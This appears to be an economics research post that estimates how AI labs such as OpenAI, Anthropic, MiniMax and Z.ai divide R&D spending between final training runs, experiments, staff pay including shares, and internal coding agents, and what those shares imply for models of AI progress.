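Research compute is what remains after subtracting serving and final training runs from total compute, and the evidence gets weaker at each step. Publicly traded companies disclose their total compute costs, or at least the part they assign to R&D, and their accounts give some idea of what serving costs. Only outside estimates exist for final training runs, and nobody has published a breakdown of the remainder.

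### OpenAI in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI gave investors documents that journalists later saw. Epoch AI, drawing on reports in The Information and The New York Times, puts OpenAI's compute costs for the year at $3bn for training, $1.8bn for inference (often rounded to $2bn) and $1bn for research, including a projection for the last quarter. By these labels, OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research.

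Epoch AI came to almost the opposite conclusion from the same reports. It estimated that R&D compute cost about $5bn and that final training runs for released models accounted for only 9.6% of that, or about $480m (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

Part of the difference comes from amortisation, which spreads a cost over several years. OpenAI spread its research compute over "multiple years" and assigned $1bn of it to 2024. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so it doubled the figure to $2bn and added the $3bn for training, for a total of $5bn. The total could have been $6bn if OpenAI used three years, or closer to $4bn if much of the $1bn was for research done in 2023. Final runs would be 8% of $6bn or 12% of $4bn, so the assumption hardly affects Epoch AI's main result.

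The labels probably matter more. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research. It could reasonably use "training" for any run that trains a model, including small test runs and runs for models it never released. Epoch AI counts only the run that produced a released version. The two accounts of 2024 are compatible if about $2.5bn of the $3bn went on other kinds of training.

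Some of that $2.5bn may have paid for large runs whose models were released after March 2025, when Epoch AI's window ends, or were never released. But the full $2.5bn would have paid for about six more runs as expensive as the one for GPT-4.5, the most expensive model in the window. It seems more likely that a good part of the money went to exploratory work. If so, the $1bn figure is much too low for research compute.

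Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give roughly $390m. The top values give about $1.2bn, still less than a quarter of spending on R&D compute. For the other models, such as GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted it into dollars. The estimates for the o-series reasoning models are especially rough, because Epoch AI assumed only that their extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on.

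Counting chips instead of dollars gives another check on the result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily in between, a mid-range estimate of the GPT-4.5 training run comes to about 9% of the chip-hours OpenAI had for all uses in 2024. This check relies on the same assumptions about the run, so it isn't fully independent, but it doesn't depend on the leaked spending figures.

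The other nine-tenths of R&D compute accounts for about $4.5bn of the estimated $6.8bn that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. This is the part that went on neither serving nor the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarises the finding as showing that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. The estimate does not support that claim, because Denain and Wu describe the remainder more broadly and include synthetic data in it.

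### Checking OpenAI's figures against its accounts

OpenAI's leaked accounts also cover 2024, when R&D expenses were $7.81bn, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). R&D compute of $5bn fits within that total and leaves $2.8bn for staff and all other R&D costs.

The figure for serving is harder to confirm. OpenAI's cost of revenue, the cost of delivering its products, was $2.65bn in 2024, well above the $1.8bn in the press reports. Revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft could explain some of the gap. Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI’s payments to Microsoft* (2025) puts these at $494m for 2024. If OpenAI counts them as a cost of revenue, about $2.2bn remains for serving and other delivery costs.

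Storyboard18 also reports that OpenAI may be spending more on inference than it earns in revenue. If that was already true in 2024, when revenue was $3.7bn, OpenAI spent at least twice as much on serving as the press reports suggested. That would be hard to reconcile with the audited accounts, in which cost of revenue and all sales and marketing expenses together came to only $3.76bn. In any case, a higher serving cost would mostly add to OpenAI's total compute bill, and would reduce R&D compute only if OpenAI had classified some serving as R&D.

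The accounts show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2bn in 2025, including $10.59bn (about 62%) for R&D and $6.05bn for cost of revenue. Zitron thinks the R&D part most likely refers to the cost of training models, although the accounts don't separate final runs from other work. On Epoch AI's figures, R&D was about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI describes the 2025 split between R&D and inference as roughly even. Payments to other suppliers might explain why this differs from the split in the Microsoft payments.

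Projections for AI labs can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI had earlier cited a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9bn on R&D compute in 2025, but OpenAI's R&D payments to Microsoft alone exceeded that.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The OpenAI estimate covers one company in one year and starts from leaked figures. To test whether the pattern was more general, Denain and Wu used the prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclose spending on R&D compute. MiniMax spent $141m from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216m from July 2024 to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared these amounts with the cost of training the models that each company released in a twelve-month window starting one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release.

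They calculated the cost of each final run as follows:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume Nvidia H800 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 25% utilisation, a training run of 10^24 operations would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $2.2m.

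Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They ran the calculation 50,000 times, drawing values at random from distributions based on these ranges. Each time, they applied the same price to every model, because market conditions affect all of a company's runs at once.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
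| R&D compute | about $5bn | $141m | $216m |
| Evidence for R&D compute | Press reports and an assumption about amortisation | Prospectus | Prospectus |
| Final runs as a share of R&D compute (estimate) | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480m | $32m | $27m |
| Remainder | $4.5bn | $109m | $189m |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model with little information available about its training. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its cost is $18m (90% interval $5m to $51m), which they consider reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%).

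Denain and Wu acknowledge that 12.2% is too low for the company excluding video, because MiniMax's R&D compute still includes video research. If video took a third of R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, final runs would be about 18% of the remainder. The uncertainty about Hailuo 02 also matters for the company as a whole. Adding $5m for that model to the roughly $17m for MiniMax's other models would put final runs at 16% of R&D compute, while adding $51m would put them at 48%, still a minority.

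The exact percentages are also uncertain because Denain and Wu give two ranges for chip utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Utilisation is lower in this kind of training, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because chips spend much of their time generating text. Using the lower range would make this part of training two to three times as expensive.

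The totals for R&D compute are also somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142m over nine months, slightly more than Denain and Wu's figure for twelve, so the two probably count different things. Z.ai's figure covers only what it paid other companies for computing services and excludes the chips it owns. In both cases, a fuller count would raise the R&D total and lower the share spent on final runs. The finding that final runs account for a minority of R&D compute therefore looks fairly safe, but the difference between 12% and 23% may mean little.

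That difference would matter if it showed how research changes as a lab approaches the frontier. A lab that is behind can learn from others which ideas work, so it should need fewer experiments for each final run. MiniMax's high share fits this theory. Denain and Wu note that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are so wide.

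These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments usually achieve lower utilisation than final training runs, because chips sit idle between jobs or while researchers fix bugs. Research therefore accounts for a smaller share of computation than of spending. Spending is the right measure for comparing compute with staff pay, since the lab pays for idle chips too.

### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

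Tom's Hardware subtracted serving from Anthropic's compute costs but did not separate out final training runs. It started with the total of $8.95bn and subtracted $2.38bn for cost of revenue and up to $640m for free access to Claude, which left at least $5.93bn for training, research and internal use.

The subtraction is correct, but Tom's Hardware's maximum of 27% for serving includes only cost of revenue, which leaves out free users. Isolating R&D requires counting them too, which raises the maximum to 34%.

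The $5.93bn is a minimum because both deductions may be too large. Cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute, such as payment processing. The limit for free access also seems high. It was $119m for the first half of 2025, almost exactly Anthropic's total spending on sales, marketing and partnerships, which suggests that Tom's Hardware used that whole category as the limit.

More seriously, Anthropic's own division of compute costs is partly a matter of choice. In its S-1, the company describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, as Tom's Hardware points out, does not disclose how it splits the cost between training, research and serving. Suppose a lab rents 100 chips and on average uses 30 for customers and 60 for research, while 10 stand idle in case customer demand rises. It could assign 30% of the bill to serving, a third if it spreads the cost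 of the idle chips in proportion to use, or 40% if it counts all the idle chips as part of serving. All three methods are defensible, and outsiders would see only the resulting figure.

Prices raise the same problem. Anthropic pays more for short-term compute and, according to The Tribune, has less compute than its customers want. If it rented the expensive chips to serve customers but assigned every use the same average price in its accounts, some of the cost of serving would appear as R&D. The $5.93bn is therefore a minimum only if one accepts Anthropic's rule for allocating costs, whatever it is.

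Nobody has estimated the cost of Anthropic's final training runs in the same way. If they took 9.6% to 22.6% of R&D compute spending, the range for the other three companies, they cost $0.6bn to $1.3bn in the half-year and left $4.6bn to $5.4bn for other R&D compute. This is only a guess, because Anthropic is much larger than MiniMax and the OpenAI estimate is two years old.

There is a good case for not counting final training runs as research. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, a newsletter article on the filing, notes that model versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Such a lab has to keep training new versions to keep its customers, much as a car maker has to retool its factory for each new model. But a final run also tests whether ideas that worked in small models still work at full size, which no smaller experiment can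 settle, so subtracting the whole cost of final runs probably removes a little research too.

OnlyCFO's figures also put an upper limit on the staff share of R&D expenses. The newsletter calculates that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, would have been 55.5% in the first half of 2026 if half of R&D expenses had counted as cost of revenue. The actual margin was about 85.4%, so R&D expenses must have been about $9.7bn. If they included all $5.93bn of compute, at most $3.8bn was left for R&D staff and other research costs. Staff then made up at most 39% of R&D expenses, a tighter limit than the 47% from company-wide totals. Excluding final runs from the total would raise the limit to between 42% and 45%.

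### What the definition does to the staff share

The choice of definition matters most for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI doesn't publish its payroll, but a commonly cited figure for its salaries that year is $700m. The table compares this figure with different measures of compute spending.

| Compute included | Amount | Salaries as a share of salaries plus compute |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute as reported, after amortisation | $1bn | 41% |
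| Research compute before amortisation, assuming two years | $2bn | 26% |
| R&D compute without final runs of released models | $4.5bn | 13% |
| All R&D compute | $5bn | 12% |
| All compute, including serving | $6.8bn | 9% |

The 41% figure is the least defensible of these as a description of research, because it compares a full year of salaries with only part of the research compute bill and leaves out any experiments that OpenAI labelled as training. The 13% figure is probably closer, though it treats all of the $4.5bn left after the subtractions as research compute. If only half of that money paid for research compute, the salary share would be 24%.

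Removing final training runs alone changes staff's share of the total only slightly, because the runs are small. The share rises from 12% to 13% at OpenAI. Using Denain and Wu's percentages for the two Chinese companies, it rises from 25% to about 30% at MiniMax and from 28% to about 31% at Z.ai. How a lab defines "research" and "training" affects the share far more.

Using a staff share of 41% rather than 12% would also change the conclusions of a model of AI progress. If conditions were ideal, so that spending shares could be read as output elasticities, 1% more researchers would raise research output by 0.41% with the higher share and by 0.12% with the lower. In Whitfill and Wu's model, with σ equal to 1 and λ at its maximum of 1, runaway growth would require φ, the exponent on the quality of existing algorithms, to exceed 0.59 with the higher share and 0.88 with the lower.

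The salary figure may be as misleading as the compute figures. The $700m presumably covers people outside research, which would make the research staff share lower. But judging by the leaked accounts, the share could be higher. If $5bn of OpenAI's $7.81bn in R&D expenses in 2024 was compute, the remaining $2.8bn was four times its reported salaries, and staff could have accounted for as much as 36% of R&D expenses. Some of the remainder went on other things, such as data, but much of it may have been pay in shares, which the salary figure leaves out.

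## Counting pay in shares as a labour cost

AI labs pay many of their employees partly in shares, and at Anthropic the shares now cost more than all other pay combined. Company accounts include pay in shares, but the amount they record can differ greatly from both what the lab gives up and what its employees receive.

### How companies record pay in shares

Labs mostly award stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it pays off if the share price rises above that level. An RSU is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually staying for a set time, often four years. During that time the award vests, meaning that it gradually becomes the employee's property. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes a common schedule under which nothing vests until the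 employee has stayed 12 months, when a quarter of the award vests at once.

A company estimates the fair value of a share award on the grant date, then records that amount as an expense over the vesting period. Suppose a lab grants a researcher 40,000 RSUs, vesting evenly over four years, when its shares are worth $10 each. The lab records the $400,000 award as an expense of $100,000 a year, even if the share price later rises to $100 or falls to $1.

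Most of Anthropic's RSUs had a second condition, which in effect required the company to list its shares on a stock market. A company records no expense for such awards until it considers the listing probable, which in practice often means until the listing happens. If the lab in the example lists 18 months after the grant, it records nothing until then and $150,000 at once for work the researcher has already done. It records the other $250,000 over the next two and a half years.

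### Anthropic's expense before and after the listing

Anthropic recorded share-based pay expenses of $286m in the first half of 2025, $1.2bn in all of 2025 and $2.2bn in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit (2026). None of this was for the restricted stock units (RSUs) that depended on a listing. If Anthropic had listed on 30 June 2026, it would have recorded another $2.9bn that day, leaving $23.7bn of RSU expense for later years.

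Anthropic has since listed, selling its shares at $83 each, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Trading began on 19 November, and the shares closed at $97.17 that day, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). The RSU charge therefore belongs in the accounts for the last quarter of 2026, which Anthropic has not yet published.

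We can roughly guess its size. Anthropic expects to record the $23.7bn over an average of about 2.1 years, or roughly $2.8bn a quarter if the expense is spread evenly. Adding two quarters of that to the $2.9bn would give about $8.5bn, not far below the $9.86bn the company spent on compute in the third quarter. New awards will add to it. After June the board approved about 91 million more RSUs worth $5.8bn, as Protos notes in *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026).

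Anthropic's total personnel costs have also been reported, and they are well below the upper limits calculated earlier. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) puts them at $4.8bn for the first nine months of 2026, including $1.71bn in the third quarter. That leaves about $3.1bn for the first half, or 18% of operating costs, compared with the earlier upper limit of 31%.

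The table compares three versions of Anthropic's staff costs for the first half of 2026 with its R&D compute spending of at least $5.93bn.

| What counts as pay | Staff costs | Staff costs as a share of staff plus R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except share-based pay | $0.9bn | 13% |
| All personnel costs as recorded | $3.1bn | 34% |
| The same, plus the RSU charge for a listing on 30 June | $6.0bn | 50% |

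The 50% is too high for a single half-year, because some of the $2.9bn was for work done earlier. But Anthropic's accounts for late 2026 will contain a similar distortion. Anyone who compared them with the previous quarter's would see a sudden shift from compute to labour, even if the company had not changed its research.

The 13% figure is also flawed, because it treats shares as free. Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic used this narrow measure, which excludes share-based pay, when it compared personnel costs with the value of its internal use of Claude. Including shares would have made those personnel costs roughly three times as large.

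Donation matching is a borderline case. Anthropic donates one share for each share given to charity by employees with offer letters from May 2024 or later. This is a job benefit, similar to an employer's pension contribution, and counting the $2.0bn charge as pay would more than double personnel costs for the third quarter. But the employees had earned the donated shares over a longer period, so the charge is a poor guide to the cost of labour in that quarter.

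Anthropic's non-compute costs jumped to about $2.5bn in the third quarter of 2025. The $1.5bn settlement of Bartz, a copyright case brought by authors, is a more likely cause than a large award of shares, because personnel costs were only $489m that quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) includes the settlement in the company's operating loss for that year.

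### Why the expense grew faster than compute

From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's share-based pay expense grew about 7.7-fold and its compute costs about 3.8-fold. Share-based pay expense can grow this fast for reasons other than labour becoming more important to the company.

Part of the growth in this expense comes from spreading each grant over several years. If a new lab grants $100m of shares every year, each time vesting over four years, it records $25m in the first year, $50m in the second, $75m in the third and $100m in the fourth. The expense quadruples even though the annual grants stay the same. Anthropic is probably still in this phase, because most of its employees are recent hires. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, less than a fifth as many as in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn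 Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

The recorded cost of a share grant also depends on the share price. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 per Anthropic share in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026. At those prices, a lab that gave each recruit the same number of shares would have recorded about ten times as much for a recruit on the later date. Anthropic may have partly offset this by granting fewer shares.

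The 7.7-fold increase isn't a good measure of growth in share-based pay, because it leaves out the RSUs. If Anthropic was replacing options with RSUs during this period, the total value of its awards grew faster than the recorded expense.

Higher pay per researcher would still raise the price of labour without increasing its quantity. Headcount doesn't depend on pay, and Anthropic's grew much more slowly than its compute costs in the year to September 2026.

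### Four prices for the same researcher

Estimating σ requires a price for research labour, and pay in shares gives at least four candidates for that price. Suppose the researcher with 40,000 RSUs joined Anthropic in mid-2025 on a cash salary of $500,000, which is realistic given the salaries in visa filings from that year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* reports that the filings list cash salaries of $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 people at Anthropic and $200,000 to $530,000 for 29 technical staff at OpenAI.

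A value of $10 per RSU is also realistic. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026) gives an average fair value of €94.62 for the RSUs that Anthropic's Irish subsidiary granted in 2025. That figure almost certainly predates Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in September 2026, so it corresponds to about €9.50, or a little over $10, per current share.

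| Measure | Annual cost of this researcher |
|---|---|
| Cash pay | $500,000 |
| Accounting expense | $500,000 before the listing; $650,000 for 2026, including the charge for earlier work |
| Cash pay plus the value of the shares at grant | $600,000 |
| Cash pay plus the value of the shares at the first day's closing price | $1.47m |

A cost-minimising employer considers the third measure when it hires. It could sell each share to an investor for about $10, so giving a researcher 40,000 shares costs existing shareholders about $400,000. The employer might lower this figure slightly because some recruits leave before their shares vest. If its managers privately expect the price to rise sharply, they may see a $10 share as costing more than $10, but they can't base the decision on the later price itself, which nobody knows yet.

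The accounting expense adds up to the same $400,000 over four years, but it is recorded at the wrong times to serve as the wage. An economist who used it that way would count this researcher's shares as free in 2025 and suddenly expensive in late 2026, although the lab made its decision in mid-2025.

The current share price does matter when a lab decides whether to keep someone. At $97.17, the shares that vest for this researcher over the next year are worth about $970,000, and the lab would keep them if the researcher left. Retaining the researcher therefore costs $1.47m a year, more than twice the estimate at the time of hiring. Shares that have already vested don't affect the decision, because the lab can't get them back.

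Gains on old awards can be very large. On 30 June 2026, the shares covered by Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2bn more than holders would have to pay for them, at an average exercise price of $2.89 a share. This gain was about six times what the company spent on compute in the previous 18 months. It mostly reflects how far earlier share prices turned out to be too low, so counting all of it as a labour cost would wrongly make compute look like a minor input.

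A worker choosing a job weighs cash plus what the shares are worth to them, which may differ from the shares' value at grant. Tax, the risk of having both a salary and much of one's wealth tied to a single company, and limits on selling all lower that worth. When Anthropic bought back shares in 2025, only staff with at least two years' service could sell, and they could sell no more than 20% of their holdings or $2m worth each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Even after the listing, eligible staff could sell only 10% of their shares at first and another 35% once the annual results were out.

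Optimism about the shares works in the other direction. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer, which let current and former employees sell shares to investors at $25.91 each. They and other holders sold $4.66bn worth, but Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says investors could not buy as many as they had planned. The people who kept their shares presumably thought they were worth more than $25.91. If recruits are as optimistic, a lab can attract them with shares that cost it less than the equivalent cash offer. The wage that matters for its choice of inputs is then lower than what the recruits think they are being paid.

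### OpenAI's pay in shares

OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5m per employee across a staff of about 4,000, according to Sabah's *OpenAI’de her çalışana 1.5 milyon dolar*, which cites a Wall Street Journal analysis. That implies a total of about $6bn, or 46% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The average was about 34 times that of 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public.

Anthropic's figure for 2025 is lower, at about $600,000 per employee based on its September headcount. The two figures are not comparable, because Anthropic had not yet recorded any cost for its restricted stock units.

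OpenAI's $6bn of share-based pay and the $10.59bn it paid Microsoft for R&D in 2025 total $16.59bn. Share-based pay is 36% of that total, without counting any salaries. Including employees outside research and omitting compute from other suppliers both push this share up, but it still suggests that salary-based estimates of labour's share, such as the 12% calculated earlier for 2024, can be far too low.

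OpenAI's employees have also sold large amounts of stock. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists tender offers of $1.5bn in November 2024 and $6.6bn in October 2025, in which outside investors bought the shares, and one of about $7bn in August 2026, in which OpenAI bought them with its own money. Adding these sums to the expense for share-based pay would count the same pay twice, because the employees were selling shares they had already received as pay.

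Tender offers raise the value of a job offer that includes shares. OpenAI isn't planning to list before 2027, so without tenders its employees couldn't easily sell their shares. Regular tenders make the shares more like cash, which should help OpenAI recruit without granting more of them.

Sabah describes OpenAI's share packages as a way to keep top researchers and engineers but gives no separate total for retention awards. Counting such awards would be especially misleading when calculating labour input. If a lab gives a researcher another $1m in shares to turn down a rival's offer, its staff costs rise by $1m but its number of researchers stays the same.

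### Researchers and other staff

Staff outside research also receive large share awards. Anthropic's Irish subsidiary sells Claude in Europe, and its recruits work in sales, legal affairs and finance. In 2025 it had an average of 22 employees and recorded €8.4m in share-based pay and €4.9m in salaries. That is an average of about €380,000 in shares and about €225,000 in salary per person.

Anthropic's UK arm had 43 employees in 2024. City AM's *Anthropic* puts its share-based pay that year at £9.6m and its wages at £12.3m, a ratio of about 0.8. In Ireland in 2025, the ratio was about 1.7. For the whole company in the first half of 2026, share-based pay was about 2.4 times all other pay. These groups do different jobs in different countries, but the figures cast doubt on any regression that assumes a constant ratio of salary to total pay.

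No published figure separates the pay of Anthropic's researchers from that of its other staff. Even if every employee worked in research, the $3.1bn in personnel costs for the first half of 2026 would be about 32% of R&D expenses, which lowers the earlier upper limit of 39%. Researchers' pay would be 28% of the combined cost of researchers and R&D compute if they received three-quarters of the $3.1bn, and 21% if they received half.

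## Research agents recorded as compute spending

Staff costs cover only people's work, even when pay in shares is counted properly. AI agents now do part of a research team's work, and labs record their cost as compute.

If a researcher spends three days writing the code for an experiment, the lab records three days of pay. If an agent writes the code instead, the lab records the cost of the chips that ran the agent as compute spending, along with the cost of the chips that run experiments. But the agent's work is cognitive labour, so it belongs in L in the production function F(K, L). Someone reading only the accounts would think the lab had replaced labour with research compute, when it had replaced human labour with the agent's labour.

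When an agent runs an experiment, the lab spends compute on internal inference for the agent and on the experiment itself. Only the inference replaces a researcher's work, because the experiment would have needed chips even if a person had set it up.

At OpenAI, agents already seem to do some work that people used to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes teams that held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance at several teams' sessions fell during 2026 as researchers turned to coding agents, and one team stopped holding them. The cost of that help has mostly shifted from staff to compute.

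Whether to count research agents as capital or labour depends on the question. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending as one measure of automation, and for that purpose agents belong with capital. Estimating how far experiments and cognitive work can replace each other requires counting agents as labour. Cunningham and colleagues keep internal inference as a separate input, which allows either treatment, but they report "No data available" for its share of research spending.

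### OpenAI's spending on agents

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the API prices that outside developers pay to run OpenAI's models from their own software. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than 1 before June.

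In a summary published on 5 October in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Edelman and Emberson find that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use, measured at API prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. They used breakpoint fits, which let the growth rate change at some date and estimate the rate before and after it.

The monthly doubling depends heavily on a few weeks in the summer. Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced OpenAI's chart on his blog, describes median spending that rises to about $150 a day by June, stays almost flat into July and then climbs to roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the doubling may reflect the arrival of one model more than a lasting trend. Four more doublings would have taken the median to $9,600 a day by mid-December.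 Part of the jump could also come from higher prices, since switching to a model with a higher list price raises spending even if the agents do no more work.

An earlier announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, but it must have been at most 1% at the start of the period, because it could not have grown to more than 100%. The staff shares calculated earlier for OpenAI in 2024 therefore probably need almost no correction for agents.

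Agentic use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, grew only about 22-fold across the whole company over the same six months. Research teams probably increased their use faster than other teams, and newer models may need more compute per token. OpenAI cautions that neither number measures research progress.

### Agent spending compared with pay

Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, which is less than the lowest cash salary in OpenAI's visa filings, $200,000. At $7,000 a day, the total is $1.75m, which is more than the $1.5m that OpenAI's employees received on average in shares.

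The median is a poor guide to total spending, because a few heavy users account for much of it. If 10% of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and another 40% use at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940 a day, or $235,000 a year. The true average is probably much higher. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, which is common for skewed quantities such as incomes, the two published figures imply an average of about $3,800 a day, or more than $900,000 a year. That would be comparable to what a lab pays a researcher, but the estimate depends on the assumed distribution and only two data points.

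The research firm Gartner projects that token costs at ordinary companies could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. Token costs for heavy users at OpenAI passed that level in 2026, at least at list prices.

### What the agents cost the lab

OpenAI doesn't pay API prices for its own models. There are at least three ways to price an agent's work, and they can give very different labour shares.

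The list price includes a profit margin, and an agent's bill also depends on how much of its text is stored for reuse. The best GPT-5.6 model costs $5 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount on text stored from a previous step, so an agent that rereads the same code hundreds of times can cost much less if that code is stored. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose 100 agents cost about $13,000 each per month, or about $3,000 each on an optimised basis.

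The marginal cost is what the lab would save by not running the agent. If the lab has already paid for the chips, this may be little more than the cost of electricity. Even the average cost, including the chips, can be far below the list price. Anthropic's cost of revenue was about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, usage with a list price of $600 would cost the lab about $90.

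If chips are scarce, the relevant cost of using them for an agent is, as at DeepMind, their value in their best other use, which may be serving customers or running experiments. OpenAI describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models grows faster than capacity. If OpenAI has to turn away customers who would have paid the list price, the list price is close to the agent's true cost.

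In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. These figures cover training rather than coding agents, but they suggest that the chips had valuable alternative uses inside the lab.

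Researchers who don't pay for their own tokens may also use agents for work that is worth less than the compute it uses. ITPro reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months after encouraging staff to use AI heavily, and then introduced caps. OpenAI's spending is evidence of what agents are worth to the lab only if someone there limits their use based on cost.

### Agent-hours and researcher-hours

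OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures how long agents ran, so it doesn't mean that they did three-quarters of the research. The hours include time agents spend watching a training run overnight or working on an approach that fails. One person can also run many agents at once. In June, users at the 99th percentile generated more than 60 agent-hours a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

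Agents also need people to direct them. They needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens that agents produced. An hour of agent time could be worth more than an hour of a researcher's time for writing routine code, and almost nothing for deciding which experiment to run.

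Prices are further evidence for this. Dividing the average spending estimated above by 3.1 gives roughly $300 to $1,200 per agent-workday at list prices. A researcher who costs $600,000 a year, the bottom of the range for DeepMind around 2018, costs $2,400 per workday. If an agent-workday could replace a researcher's workday in every task, a lab trying to keep costs down would stop hiring researchers at those prices. OpenAI spends far more than $600,000 a year on some of its staff, so it presumably believes their time is worth several times as much as an agent's.

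### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic reports how many agents are at work and how much of its research they lead, but not what they cost. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, almost six for every employee. At $3,000 to $13,000 per agent per month, the two figures from the developer's bill, they would cost $90m to $390m a month. Anthropic's agents may use far more or far less compute than the developer's, so this estimate gives only an order of magnitude.

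It is at least consistent with Anthropic's own estimate of the value of its internal use of Claude. Rai reported that the company put this value above its monthly personnel costs, which averaged about $150m in the first half of the year, excluding share-based pay.

Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the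 starting figure for AL4 as 1% in March.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages, so the ratings could be wrong in ways that outsiders can't check. Even if they are accurate, 26% of the work is not 26% of the labour input. A lab might give Claude the tasks that are easiest to describe, which may not be the tasks that progress depends on.

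If agents added a great deal of useful labour, progress should speed up. Anthropic's published estimates of its own pace had not reached a sustained doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was at least 1.5 times the earlier pace in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5.

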